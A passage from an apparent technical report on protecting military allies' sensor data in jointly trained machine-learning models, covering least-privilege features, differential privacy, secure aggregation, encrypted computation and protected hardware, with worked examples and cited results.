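Even if a partner removed every trace of its sensor, the features would still contain other information. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) examines whether features can reveal only what a task requires. This resembles the computer security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs.

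The answer to the task already reveals something. If only one of an ally's radars covers the Arctic, the label "icebreaker" suggests which radar took the image. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and accept it as unavoidable. They then ask how much the features add to it, and require that for every attribute S,

P(guess S from features and answer) / P(guess S from answer alone) ≤ 2^γ

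Each P is the success rate of the best possible guesser. If γ is 0, the features reveal nothing beyond the answer.

The theorem applies when any input could in principle have any of the labels. Under that condition, the features can't improve accuracy on the task by more than the same factor, 2^γ, so the more they help with the task, the more they must reveal about something else. If features raise accuracy on the task from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, there must be another attribute that they make at least 1.8 times easier to guess than the label alone does. For example, the chance of guessing that attribute correctly could rise from 50% to 90%, or from 10% to 18%.

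This happens because useful features reflect how ambiguous an image is. Suppose two images are both labeled "tank", but one is almost certainly a tank and the other could easily be a truck. Someone who sees the features can tell, as they couldn't from the labels, that the second image was ambiguous, perhaps because the vehicle was far away or the sensor was poor.

The theorem doesn't identify which attribute leaks, and that attribute could be harmless. A partner can still hide one chosen fact, such as the receiver, so the theorem is compatible with the radio results. The theorem doesn't hold when each input has only one possible label, because the features could then contain only the label. Military images are often too ambiguous to meet that condition.

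Stadler and colleagues tested the theory on about 13,000 face photographs labelled for 12 attributes, such as smiling or heavy make-up. They trained each model to predict one attribute and had an attacker use its features to guess the others. For every task, the features improved the attacker's guesses about at least one other attribute by more than they improved the model's accuracy on the task.

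They then used gradient reversal to suppress the attribute that leaked most. This reduced its leakage but made another attribute leak more. They saw the same trade-off in the gradients that partners exchange in joint training. They also prove that least-privilege features can't offer a better trade-off than local differential privacy, which adds random noise to what each participant sends. A coalition that suppresses traces of a receiver should therefore check again for leaks of other secrets, such as location or time of day.

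### Editing the weights after training

A partner that does not want to retrain a finished model can adjust its weights instead. Once Stock and colleagues had a meta-classifier, they could defeat it this way in less than a minute, but other meta-classifiers could often still identify the property.

Average results could mislead an owner about whether a defence has worked. After Stock and colleagues adjusted digit models against about ten meta-classifiers, new meta-classifiers gave the right property an average probability close to 50%. That looks like success, but the average combined some meta-classifiers that were still reliably right with others that were confidently wrong. An attacker who discovered that a meta-classifier was consistently wrong could reverse its answers. An owner should therefore test a defence against many separately trained attackers and look at each one's results.

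Ganju and colleagues suggested a simpler way to disguise weights. It works for neurons that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. If s is such a function, then

3 s(2x₁ − x₂) = 1.5 s(4x₁ − 2x₂)

The owner can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing the model's output. This could reduce the accuracy of a meta-classifier that reads the weights, but an attacker could undo it by scaling every neuron to a standard size. Rescaling also gives no protection against attacks that use only the model's outputs, because the outputs stay the same.

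### Sharing synthetic data

A partner can also train a generator on its recordings and share only the artificial recordings that the generator produces. Synthetic data can reduce what an attacker learns about a whole dataset. When Stock and colleagues trained income-prediction models on artificial records, an attack that inferred the proportion of men and women was right 61.5% of the time, down from 91.5%. That is still better than guessing, and the attacker again didn't adapt to the defense.

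Medical researchers have run the most direct tests of whether synthetic images can be traced to their source. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that uses chest scans of tuberculosis patients. In 2025, competitors had to identify which subset of the real data a generator had learned from, and several teams were right more than 98% of the time.

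In 2026, the competitors had to decide which of 2,140 real scans had been used to train a different type of generator. No entry did better than guessing. One team had done very well on the practice data, probably because its models had memorised quirks of it. Together, the two results suggest that synthetic images can reveal which collection they came from even when they don't reveal which images it contained. The comparison isn't exact because the generators were different.

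Other generators did expose individual scans. In another part of the 2026 competition, teams trained their own generators on scans of 149 patients and submitted 5,000 artificial scans each. An attacker with only the artificial scans from one realistic entry, which had no special privacy protection, could distinguish training scans from others with an AUC of about 0.80.

Andrei and colleagues put more emphasis on a test that assigned each artificial scan to the training patient it most resembled. In every entry except one with very poor images, more than 90% of the patients were the closest match for at least one scan. They interpret this as almost complete leakage of patients' identities. However, the score does not account for matches that would occur without leakage. With 5,000 scans and 149 patients, or about 34 scans per patient, a generator trained on entirely different people might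 also have matched most of them.

Generators can also reproduce marks left by earlier processing. *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a model whose final training images often contained large flat areas, some apparently left by covering up colour cards. Many of the generated images also contained flat rectangles. If a military partner blacked out the coordinates on its drone footage, a generator trained on that footage might reproduce the black boxes, and their position could identify the type of drone.

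Another weakness is that a generator that imitates a dataset well also reproduces its proportions. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, were vulnerable in a wide range of tests to property inference, which can reveal these proportions. One defence steers the generator to change the proportion the owner wants to hide, but *QuanText* (2026) warns that an attacker can still infer the original proportion from other attributes correlated with it. If a partner generated extra daytime images to hide that it collects mostly at night, those images might still show the empty roads typical of night.

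None of these tests measured whether synthetic images preserve the noise pattern of an individual sensor. A partner could check its own synthetic images by running the usual camera-matching test on them before releasing them.

### An illustration with two radars

In this example with invented figures, Ally A has a secret radar that can separate objects 0.3 metres apart, while Ally B's radar has a resolution of 1 metre. They want to train a joint model to recognise vehicles, and A decides to degrade its images to B's resolution first.

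The simplest way is to average the brightness of A's images over blocks one metre across, but this could give away the secret. Radar images of even ground look grainy because echoes from many small objects interfere with one another. At a radar's full resolution, the standard deviation of this graininess, called speckle, is about equal to the average brightness. Averaging *n* independent points reduces it to 1/√*n* of the average. Each one-metre block contains about 11 of A's points, so the standard deviation falls to about 0.30 of the average. If B measures this on a field, it can calculate that

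*n* = 1 / 0.30² ≈ 11 points per square metre

and that each point is therefore about 0.3 metres across.

A can avoid this by cutting the fine detail out of the image's spectrum before calculating brightness. The resolution of a radar along its line of sight is

resolution = c / (2 × bandwidth)

where c is the speed of light. A's radar needs a bandwidth of 500 megahertz for 0.3 metres, while B's needs 150 megahertz for 1 metre. A keeps only 150 megahertz of its spectrum, makes a similar cut in the other direction and stores the result with the same pixel spacing as B's images. The speckle then looks like B's.

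The joint model loses a lot of detail. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 270 pixels at A's full resolution but only about 25 at the reduced resolution. The model may still distinguish tanks from trucks, but it is less likely to distinguish two variants of the same tank. A can recover some of this detail by privately training its own copy further on the original images, as long as it never shares that copy.

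In return, A conceals its radar's bandwidth and best resolution. The joint weights can't reveal them through fine detail either, because the model never trained on that detail. But B can still learn which areas A's radar imaged and, from the shadows, at what angle. The darkest surfaces may also reveal the radar's sensitivity, because cutting the spectrum reduces receiver noise and ground echoes by about the same amount. A could add noise to hide this, but that would reduce accuracy further.

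B also has to disclose its resolution so that A can match it. If the resolution is secret too, the allies could agree to degrade all their images to 1.5 metres. Each would then learn only that the other's radar can achieve 1.5 metres or better, but the tank's image would shrink to about 11 points.

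## Limiting leakage by adding noise during training

Developers achieve differential privacy by adding random noise while the model trains. This limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a partner that degrades its images or edits its weights can test the result only against attacks it has thought of. The limit applies to whatever the developers choose to protect, usually one record at a time, so it hides a single photograph much better than it hides the camera that took 10,000 photographs.

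### What the definition promises

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other doesn't. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means stronger protection. When δ (delta) is 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

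*Picture the Epsilon* (2026) explains that the inequality also limits how well any test can tell whether a photograph was in the training set. Suppose a test gives a positive 1% of the time when the photograph was not in the set. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, the test can give a positive at most 2.7% of the time when the photograph was in the set.

Under pure differential privacy, no result can multiply an attacker's odds by more than e^ε. If an ally thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner trained on a leaked photograph, a result could raise that to at most 23% when ε is 1 and 45% when ε is 2. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.7%, so the guarantee is close to worthless, although the survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) notes that such large values still provide some defence in practice.

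The number δ allows for a small chance of failure. A program that publishes one randomly chosen record out of 10,000 satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001, because any given record has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure. But the program exposes a record every time it runs, so developers set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

### Private gradient training

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Google and Meta have used, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026). It changes ordinary training as follows:

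1. The computer picks a random batch and calculates a separate gradient for each record.
2. It measures each gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. It divides by the batch size, updates the weights and repeats.

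Suppose a model has two weights, C is 1, and a batch contains two records. The first record's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second record's gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). If σ is 1, the noise might be (−0.7, 1.2), which changes the sum to (0.2, 1.6) and the update's direction by about 59 degrees.

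Large batches reduce this problem, because the sum of the gradients grows while the noise stays the same size. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers trained a language model with a billion weights at ε = 2, using 2,048 specialised chips and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. With their σ of 0.61, the noise in each averaged gradient had a total length of about 4% of C. An ally that used the same σ to train an image model with 11 million weights in batches of 32 would add noise about 64 times as long as C to an averaged gradient that can't be longer than C.

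Every training step adds to the privacy loss. Programs called privacy accountants calculate the total from the noise, batch size, number of steps and dataset size, as *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) describes. The total usually grows more slowly than the number of steps. Losses from separate training runs on the same records also add up. If a coalition retrained its model every month with pure differential privacy at ε = 1, a record used all year would have a total ε of up to 12.

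The privacy guarantee covers all the noisy gradients as well as the final weights, according to *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Variational Inference* (2024). A partner that adds the noise on its own computers therefore doesn't have to trust the server, and nothing the recipients do with the updates can weaken the protection.

### From one record to a whole sensor

A guarantee for one record weakens as the number of related records grows. Under pure differential privacy, removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing a second can change it by the same factor again, so for *k* records the limit is

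e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

The effective privacy budget for a group of *k* records is therefore *k* times ε. One second of drone video at 30 frames per second contains 30 records, so with ε = 1 per frame, the limit for the whole second is 30. A limit that high allows an attacker to be practically certain that the drone filmed a site.

If a secret camera supplied 10,000 images, the limit is e^10,000, which has more than 4,300 digits. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a limit this large rules out nothing. An attacker might still fail to detect the camera, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect that. To keep the total budget for the camera's images at 1, each image would need a budget of 0.0001, which requires roughly 10,000 times as much noise.

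A privacy guarantee for single records may still reveal facts about the whole dataset. Suppose 4,000 of an ally's 10,000 images were taken at night. The ally can publish this count with pure differential privacy at ε = 1 by adding random noise that typically changes it by about one. A partner who sees 4,001 can't tell whether any particular night image was in the set, but knows almost exactly what share of the images were taken at night. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, point out that differential privacy was designed to allow this kind of learning about a whole dataset.

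A careful privacy guarantee may still cover less than it seems to. Sinha and colleagues protect sequences of 1,024 tokens and count repeated sequences separately, but some documents could appear up to seven times in their training data. Under the simple rule of multiplying the privacy budget by the number of copies, a short document with seven copies has a budget of 14 instead of 2. Its δ is also larger.

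Developers can choose to protect a larger unit than a single record. *Picture the Epsilon* protects people's identities in released images by treating every pair of identities as neighbours, however different they look. A partner with 500 cameras could similarly treat all the images from one camera as a single record and clip their combined gradient. This might work if each camera supplied a small share of the data. If one secret radar supplied all the data, hiding the radar would mean hiding the partner's whole contribution.

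### Protecting a whole partner

In federated learning, developers can define D and D′ as training sets with and without all of one partner's data. Each partner then clips its whole update instead of each record's gradient. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Xu, Hu and Kotevska, 2025) describes a version in which each partner adds part of the noise and secure aggregation reveals only the noisy sum.

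This would hide a partner's sensors along with everything else about its data, but it also limits how much the others can gain from that partner. Suppose that without ally B's data, the joint training method has a 5% chance of producing a detector that finds 90% of missile launchers. At ε = 1 and with negligible δ, adding B's data can raise that chance to at most 14%. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so better software can't avoid it. With thousands of participants, a model can improve a lot without depending much on any one of them, but a coalition of two exists because each partner needs the other's data.

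The noise also becomes harder to tolerate. Xu and colleagues prove that the following amount is enough:

σ² = 7q²T(ε + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here q is the share of participants that take part in each round and T is the number of rounds. With n participants, qn take part in each round, and the noise in their average update has standard deviation σC/(qn). Since σ is proportional to q, the q cancels, and the noise is proportional to 1/n. For the same ε, δ and T, each average update would have 200 times as much noise with three partners as with 600 participants.

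Small coalitions face two further problems. Xu and colleagues set δ, the chance of failure, to 1/n^1.1 for n participants. That is about 0.0009 for 600 participants but 0.30 for three, which is far too high. Each partner also knows the noise it added and can subtract it. With two partners, this removes half the variance of the noise, so the other partner would have to add more.

### Oak Ridge's method for partners with different requirements

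Allies are unlikely to agree on one privacy budget. The usual solution is to apply the strictest partner's budget to everyone, which adds more noise than the others need. Xu and colleagues developed GDPFed, a method that groups participants by their privacy requirements. The server receives a separate noisy sum from each group, and the amount of noise depends on the strictest requirement in that group.

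An improved version, GDPFed+, calculates how often each group should take part. In one test with privacy budgets of 2, 6 and 12, it selected about 4%, 10% and 17% of the members of the three groups in each round. It also sets the smallest values in each group's sum to zero after adding the noise, which removes noise from weights that matter little. The table shows percentage accuracy on new data.

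| Method | Clothing images | House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 79.0 | 84.1 | 56.4 | 60.6 |
| Strictest budget for everyone | 71.9 | 40.8 | 32.1 | 35.0 |
| GDPFed | 74.0 | 59.1 | 34.0 | 37.6 |
| GDPFed+ | 75.8 | 71.1 | 38.8 | 42.0 |

In tests with between 600 and 6,000 participants, GDPFed+ recovered most of the lost accuracy on house numbers but less than a third of it on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research boosts privacy, security in federated AI* says that the method also suits "small collaborations with just a few partners", but the published tests don't support this. If three allies each had a different privacy requirement, each group would contain one ally. Secure aggregation within the group would then hide nothing, and only the ally's own noise would protect its data.

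The allies would also have to disclose their budgets, which could show whose data were most sensitive. Overlapping data weaken the guarantee further. If two groups with budgets of 2 and 6 both trained on the same satellite image, the image's effective budget could be as high as 8.

### Protecting a chosen fact about the data

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings take a different approach, which they call attribute privacy. The owner lists the secrets it wants to hide, such as "most of the images came from the new camera" and "most came from the old one". It also specifies a set of plausible ways in which the data could have arisen, each written θ. For every pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ and every θ, the released result must satisfy

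P(M(X) ∈ T | sᵢ, θ) ≤ e^ε P(M(X) ∈ T | sⱼ, θ) + δ

where X is the dataset and T is any set of possible results. This resembles the earlier inequality, but it compares two facts about a whole dataset instead of two datasets that differ by one record.

The framework can protect information about either the dataset or the population it came from. A hospital may not mind people knowing how common a disease is in the region but want to hide how many of its own patients have it. Similarly, a navy might not mind its allies knowing how often submarines pass through a strait but want to hide how many of its recordings contain one.

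The researchers give an example with four records, which in a coalition could be images. Suppose an ally wants to publish how many of four images show tanks without revealing how many came from a secret camera. The ally assumes that an image from either camera has between a 40% and 60% chance of showing a tank. The most revealing comparison is between none and all four of the images coming from the secret camera, with the chance of a tank at 60% in one case and 40% in the other.

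The required noise depends on how far apart the two probability distributions for the count are. One can be turned into the other without moving any probability by more than one tank, so the ally needs noise of scale 1/ε. Ordinary differential privacy for a group of four would need 4/ε. If the chance of a tank could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the scale rises to 2/ε, and with no assumption it rises to 4/ε. The method needs less noise only because the ally has assumed something about its data, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is wrong.

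Another version adds noise that follows a bell curve, with variance

(cΔ/ε)² − V

Here Δ is the most the secret can change the expected result, V is the result's natural variance when the secret is fixed, and c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). For example, if the secret changes an average brightness by up to 2 levels, V is 9, ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 9.2 levels. If the secret made no difference to the average, the ally could publish the average without noise.

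These methods assume that records are independent, which is false for successive video frames. They also suit published averages and counts better than neural networks. To apply them to weights, an owner would have to know how each secret changes the probability distribution over millions of weight values. The owner could estimate this with shadow models, but the estimate wouldn't prove that the secrets are protected.

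| What the guarantee protects | What it hides | What may still leak | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | Whether a particular image was in the training set | The type of sensor, the share of night images | Noise overwhelms small datasets |
| One partner | All facts specific to that partner's data | Facts the other partners' data also reveal | Leaves little benefit from a small coalition |
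| A chosen attribute | The facts the owner listed | Facts it didn't list | Needs a reliable statistical model of the data |

Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, give a way to measure leakage about one attribute across all the training records. If the leakage is η, any unbiased estimate of a single value must have a standard deviation of at least 1/η. With η = 0.02, that is 50 brightness levels for a pixel. But errors can cancel out across images, so the minimum standard deviation for the average of that pixel over 10,000 images is only 0.5 levels. The paper gives the calculation only for generalised linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks. Attackers with prior knowledge can also make biased estimates that are more accurate.

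### Why passing a membership test is not enough

MELLODDY's researchers reasoned that if membership inference fails, more ambitious attacks will probably fail too. Tai (2026) proves in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* that such attacks can sometimes succeed even when membership inference fails. The paper concerns features computed from EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. The attributes in the paper describe the signal's strength at different frequencies.

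In Tai's mathematical model, the features contain the attributes at strength α, along with unrelated information, and the owner adds noise of variance σ². A simple decoder can then recover estimates whose correlation with the true attributes is

1 / √(1 + σ²/α)

The correlation is still 0.71 when the noise variance equals α, and 0.5 when it is three times α. To link a recording to a known person, an attacker has to find which person's average is closest, and the guarantee that this will work can disappear at noise levels where the correlation stays high. Tai shows that this can happen even when membership inference barely beats guessing. Therefore, neither a limit on membership inference nor the loss of the identification guarantee limits attribute leakage in general. The theorem shows that such cases exist for features, but it doesn't show that any real encoder behaves this way, and it doesn't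 directly cover weights.

Experiments were broadly consistent with this. With one encoder and 20 people, the attacker linked about 92% of recordings to the right person without noise and 26% with a lot of noise. The attacker's correlation with the true attributes, measured as the advantage over meaningless features, fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so noise that stopped most identification still left a clear signal about those attributes.

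Tai also used DP-SGD to train a classifier on the features to tell sleep from waking. At ε = 4 and ε = 8, the measured leakage was about the same as without noise. This is only weak evidence that DP-SGD doesn't limit leakage, because the encoder was already fixed and noise in the classifier's training couldn't change the features. The attribute tested for leakage also appears to be the sleep state itself, which any useful classifier has to reveal.

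### What private training costs in accuracy

Image classifiers trained with differential privacy have become more accurate, at least on easy tasks. On MNIST's handwritten digits, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a new method that was more accurate than DP-SGD at every ε tested. At ε = 0.5, it came close to the accuracy of the same network trained without noise. Digits are much easier to recognise than vehicles in aerial images, so a coalition shouldn't expect such a small loss of accuracy. Loosening the privacy budget can recover only part of the loss. In an example from *The Federation Strikes Back*, accuracy fell from 86% without noise to 67% at ε = 2, and was still only 73% at ε = 8.

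Adding noise during training reduces accuracy most when the dataset is small. *Explainable Differential Privacy-Hyperdimensional Computing for Balancing Privacy and Transparency in Additive Manufacturing* (2024) tested models that detect defects in 3D printing. At ε = 1 with 1,000 training samples, a common image network trained with DP-SGD was 14% accurate. With 3,500 samples, the best network trained that way reached 61%. The paper's method, which spreads what it learns evenly over very long lists of numbers, reached 73% with 1,000 samples and 94% with 3,500. The researchers ran the standard methods themselves, so specialists in DP-SGD might get higher accuracy from them. A coalition with a few hundred radar images of a rare vehicle would have even less data.

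Language models show a similar gap. When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest openly available language model trained privately from the start. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019.

| Test | Gemma 3 | VaultGemma | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 71.3 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
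| Choosing how a passage continues | 61.0 | 39.1 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 39.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. But they found no memorised text when they prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training samples, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some. This is a benefit for an agency worried about exposing individual reports.

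Private fine-tuning of an existing model also has a drawback. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that didn't exist when the model was first trained. They then had it write articles on those subjects and measured what share of its claims the original articles supported.

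Ordinary fine-tuning raised that share from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it only to 33.8% at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. On science topics, which the model had probably seen before, the loss was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5% at ε = 8. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles. A common measure of how well a model predicts text did not reveal the problem and often gave the private model a better score.

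Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times in the training data before a privately trained model learned it. With stricter privacy budgets, the model didn't learn even the facts that appeared most often in their tests. It also tended to make false statements instead of omitting what it hadn't learned. A new weapon might appear in only one intelligence report, so a privately trained model could give an ally a plausible but wrong answer about it.

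## Encrypted training, protected hardware and the detection of sabotage

Partners can also use cryptography or special hardware to hide their data and updates from one another during training. These methods don't need lasting noise, so they usually reduce accuracy only slightly. But they take more time and network capacity, require new kinds of trust, and can make it harder to notice a partner who sabotages the model.

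### Adding up updates that nobody can read

In federated learning, the server needs only the sum of the partners' updates. Secure aggregation lets it calculate that sum without reading any single update. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DisAgg*, describe the standard method, in which each pair of partners agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it:

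y_i = x_i + Σ_{j<i} m_ij − Σ_{j>i} m_ij (mod p)

Here x_i is partner i's update, rounded to a whole number, m_ij is the mask that partners i and j share, and y_i is what partner i sends. "Mod p" means numbers wrap around at p, like hours on a clock.

Suppose three allies, A, B and C, want to add up their updates to one weight, using arithmetic that wraps around at 100. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 56.

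| Partner | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −37 − 81 | −114, which wraps to 86 |
| B | 9 | +37 − 56 | −10, which wraps to 90 |
| C | 2 | +81 + 56 | 139, which wraps to 39 |

The server adds 86, 90 and 39 to get 215, which wraps to 15, the true sum of 4, 9 and 2. The server learns nothing about A's update from 86 alone, because a random mask makes every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. Real systems do this for every weight and wrap around at about four billion or more. Mehmood and colleagues found that the rounding then has a negligible effect on the model.

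If C's satellite link fails before it sends its number, the masks it shares with A and B don't cancel. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the usual remedy, in which partners give one another pieces of their secrets in advance so that the others can help the server reconstruct the missing masks. But if C's number then arrives late, the server could use those masks to read it. To prevent this, the paper also describes giving each partner a second, private mask. The others help the server remove either a partner's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

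Secure aggregation can't hide an update in a coalition of two, because each partner can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. With three partners, if A's update is 4 and the sum is 15, A learns only that B and C contributed 11 together. But if C drops out of a round, A and B can each work out the other's update, so a coalition of three should abandon any round that one partner misses.

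Two of the three partners could also pool what they know to work out the third's update. Mehmood and colleagues guarantee only that colluding participants learn nothing beyond the sum of the others' updates, and in a coalition of three, that sum is the third partner's update.

Secure aggregation stops a server from running gradient inversion on one partner's update, but it doesn't limit what the sum of the updates reveals. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a civilian review, warns that an attacker may still recover attributes from combined updates.

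### Computing on divided secrets

Multi-party computation goes further by letting partners train a model without any of them seeing the full data, the updates or the weights during training. Each secret number is split into random-looking shares held by different servers, and no server can work out the number alone. For example, an ally could split 6 into 71 and 35, which add up to 106 and give 6 when the total wraps around at 100.

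To add two secrets, each server adds the shares it holds. Multiplying is harder. A dealer first gives the servers shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, and then use

xy = c + db + ea + de

If x is 6, y is 7, a is 4 and b is 5, then c is 20, and both d and e are 2. The result is 20 + 10 + 8 + 4 = 42. The servers calculate it in shares, so neither sees the 42. Revealing d and e is safe because a and b are random, but the dealer knows a and b and could use them to recover x and y. So the partners have to trust that the dealer won't collude with anyone.

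The servers must exchange messages for every round of multiplications, which makes training slow. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model by current standards, for one organisation with private examples and another with a private LoRA adapter. Learning to classify short sentences from 32 examples took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and 27.7 hours on a slower one with longer delays. Each side exchanged 3.9 terabytes. With longer texts, training took 126 hours on the slower network. Accuracy on the short sentences was 86.4%, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training.

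Xie and colleagues also showed why hiding only part of the computation can fail. Some earlier methods protected the examples but let their owner see intermediate results. The owner could use the results from one training step on 32 examples to build a copy of the other side's adapter that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs.

Encrypted training is more practical for smaller models. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) reports training a medical model in about 20 minutes on a fast network and 45 minutes on one with a fifth of the capacity. The hospitals sent shares of their data to three dedicated servers and didn't have to stay online. Three allies could each run one server, provided they trusted one another's operators not to pool the shares.

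Sandia developed a variant for networks of radio sensors, which Berry, Ganti and colleagues describe in *Adapting Secure MultiParty Computation to Support Machine Learning*. Each sensor keeps its own data and doesn't send out even shares of it, and the system protects only the model. The design lets organisations that can't share any data take part, and it reduces communication enough for low-power devices.

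The system is designed to keep working when sensors fail or an enemy captures them. In a demonstration, four drones took photographs and classified them using Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. A captured drone could still expose its own recordings, because each device is responsible for protecting its data. The mathematical guarantee covers only devices that follow the procedure. The algorithms were also for linear regression, which is much simpler than a neural network.

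### Training on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't decrypt. A simplified version of RSA, a common cipher, shows how this is possible. It encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The encrypted form of 8 is also 17, so the server has multiplied 2 by 4 using only their encrypted forms.

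Modern schemes can add and multiply encrypted numbers, which is enough to train a neural network. But each multiplication limits how much more calculation can be done on the result, so the server must keep refreshing the numbers, which is slow.

In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) used encrypted training to teach a network to read handwritten digits. Ten passes through 4,800 images took about 49 minutes on one graphics processor, and the network was 90.35% accurate, compared with 90.41% for the same network trained without encryption. An earlier run on an ordinary processor took more than 40 hours.

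The images had only 196 pixels each, and the network had 6,784 weights. ResNet-18, the image model in several earlier examples, has about 1,600 times as many weights. Training Mihara's network without encryption would take seconds.

In Mihara's system, the partners don't have to trust the server with their secrets, but a single key owner can decrypt everything, which wouldn't suit allies who want to hide data from one another. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) explores encryption with several secret keys, but for averaging updates rather than for all of training.

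### Protected hardware

Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, which keeps a program's data encrypted in memory so that the computer's operator can't read it. The processor also signs a record of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. An ally could use this record to check that a server abroad was running the agreed training program before sending it any data.

Training on protected hardware is much faster than the cryptographic methods because the processor works on unencrypted data internally. Most of the extra time goes to encrypting messages between processors. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that protected training on four graphics processors took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Sending gradients in larger batches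 reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to about three times.

Newer equipment seems to have removed most of this overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured an overhead of 10% to 13% when training on eight processors in one machine, and about 1% to 3% when running a finished model on well-configured systems. The two studies used different models and software, so the hardware may not explain the whole improvement. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured speed but did not test security.

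The partners have to trust the manufacturers, whose keys authenticate the attestation, and anyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers used physical access to defeat hardware protections of this kind. This is a serious weakness for a coalition, because an ally that hosts the server could have undisturbed access to it for months. Partners could reduce the risk by guarding the machine jointly or placing it with a neutral host.

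### What the finished model still discloses

All these methods hide the computation, but the finished model still discloses whatever its weights contain about the training data. Suppose three allies train a radar model by multi-party computation without error, and each receives the weights. Those weights are almost the same as ordinary training would produce, so a partner can still use shadow models to look for signs of an ally's sensor, or test whether a particular image was in the training set.

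Mihara states that encrypted training does not protect against inference from the decrypted model, and Xie and colleagues do not consider attacks that need only the finished adapter. To limit this leakage, the partners have to change what the model learns, for example by removing sensor traces from the data or adding noise for differential privacy.

They could also decide never to release the weights. The model would stay encrypted or divided among servers, and users would receive only its answers. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares these approaches on two image models. The table shows the seconds needed to process one image, including preparation. The multi-party figures are for the more established of the two protocols tested.

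| Model | Multi-party, local network | Multi-party, slow long-distance network | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.07 | 14 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, 224 × 224 pixels | 2.5 | 59 | 164 (estimated) |

Huang and colleagues consider the local figures optimistic because it is hard to guarantee that servers in one place are independent of each other. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that software for multi-party computation ran models roughly 50 to 200 times slower than normal, even without network delay.

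These delays might be acceptable for analysts studying satellite images, but not for a drone looking for moving vehicles. Users could still attack the model through its answers, although the servers could limit how many questions each user asks.

### How a partner can sabotage a model

A partner that receives data or weights also has to consider whether they are safe to use. An ally, or an enemy who has broken into an ally's systems, could poison the model through altered data or updates.

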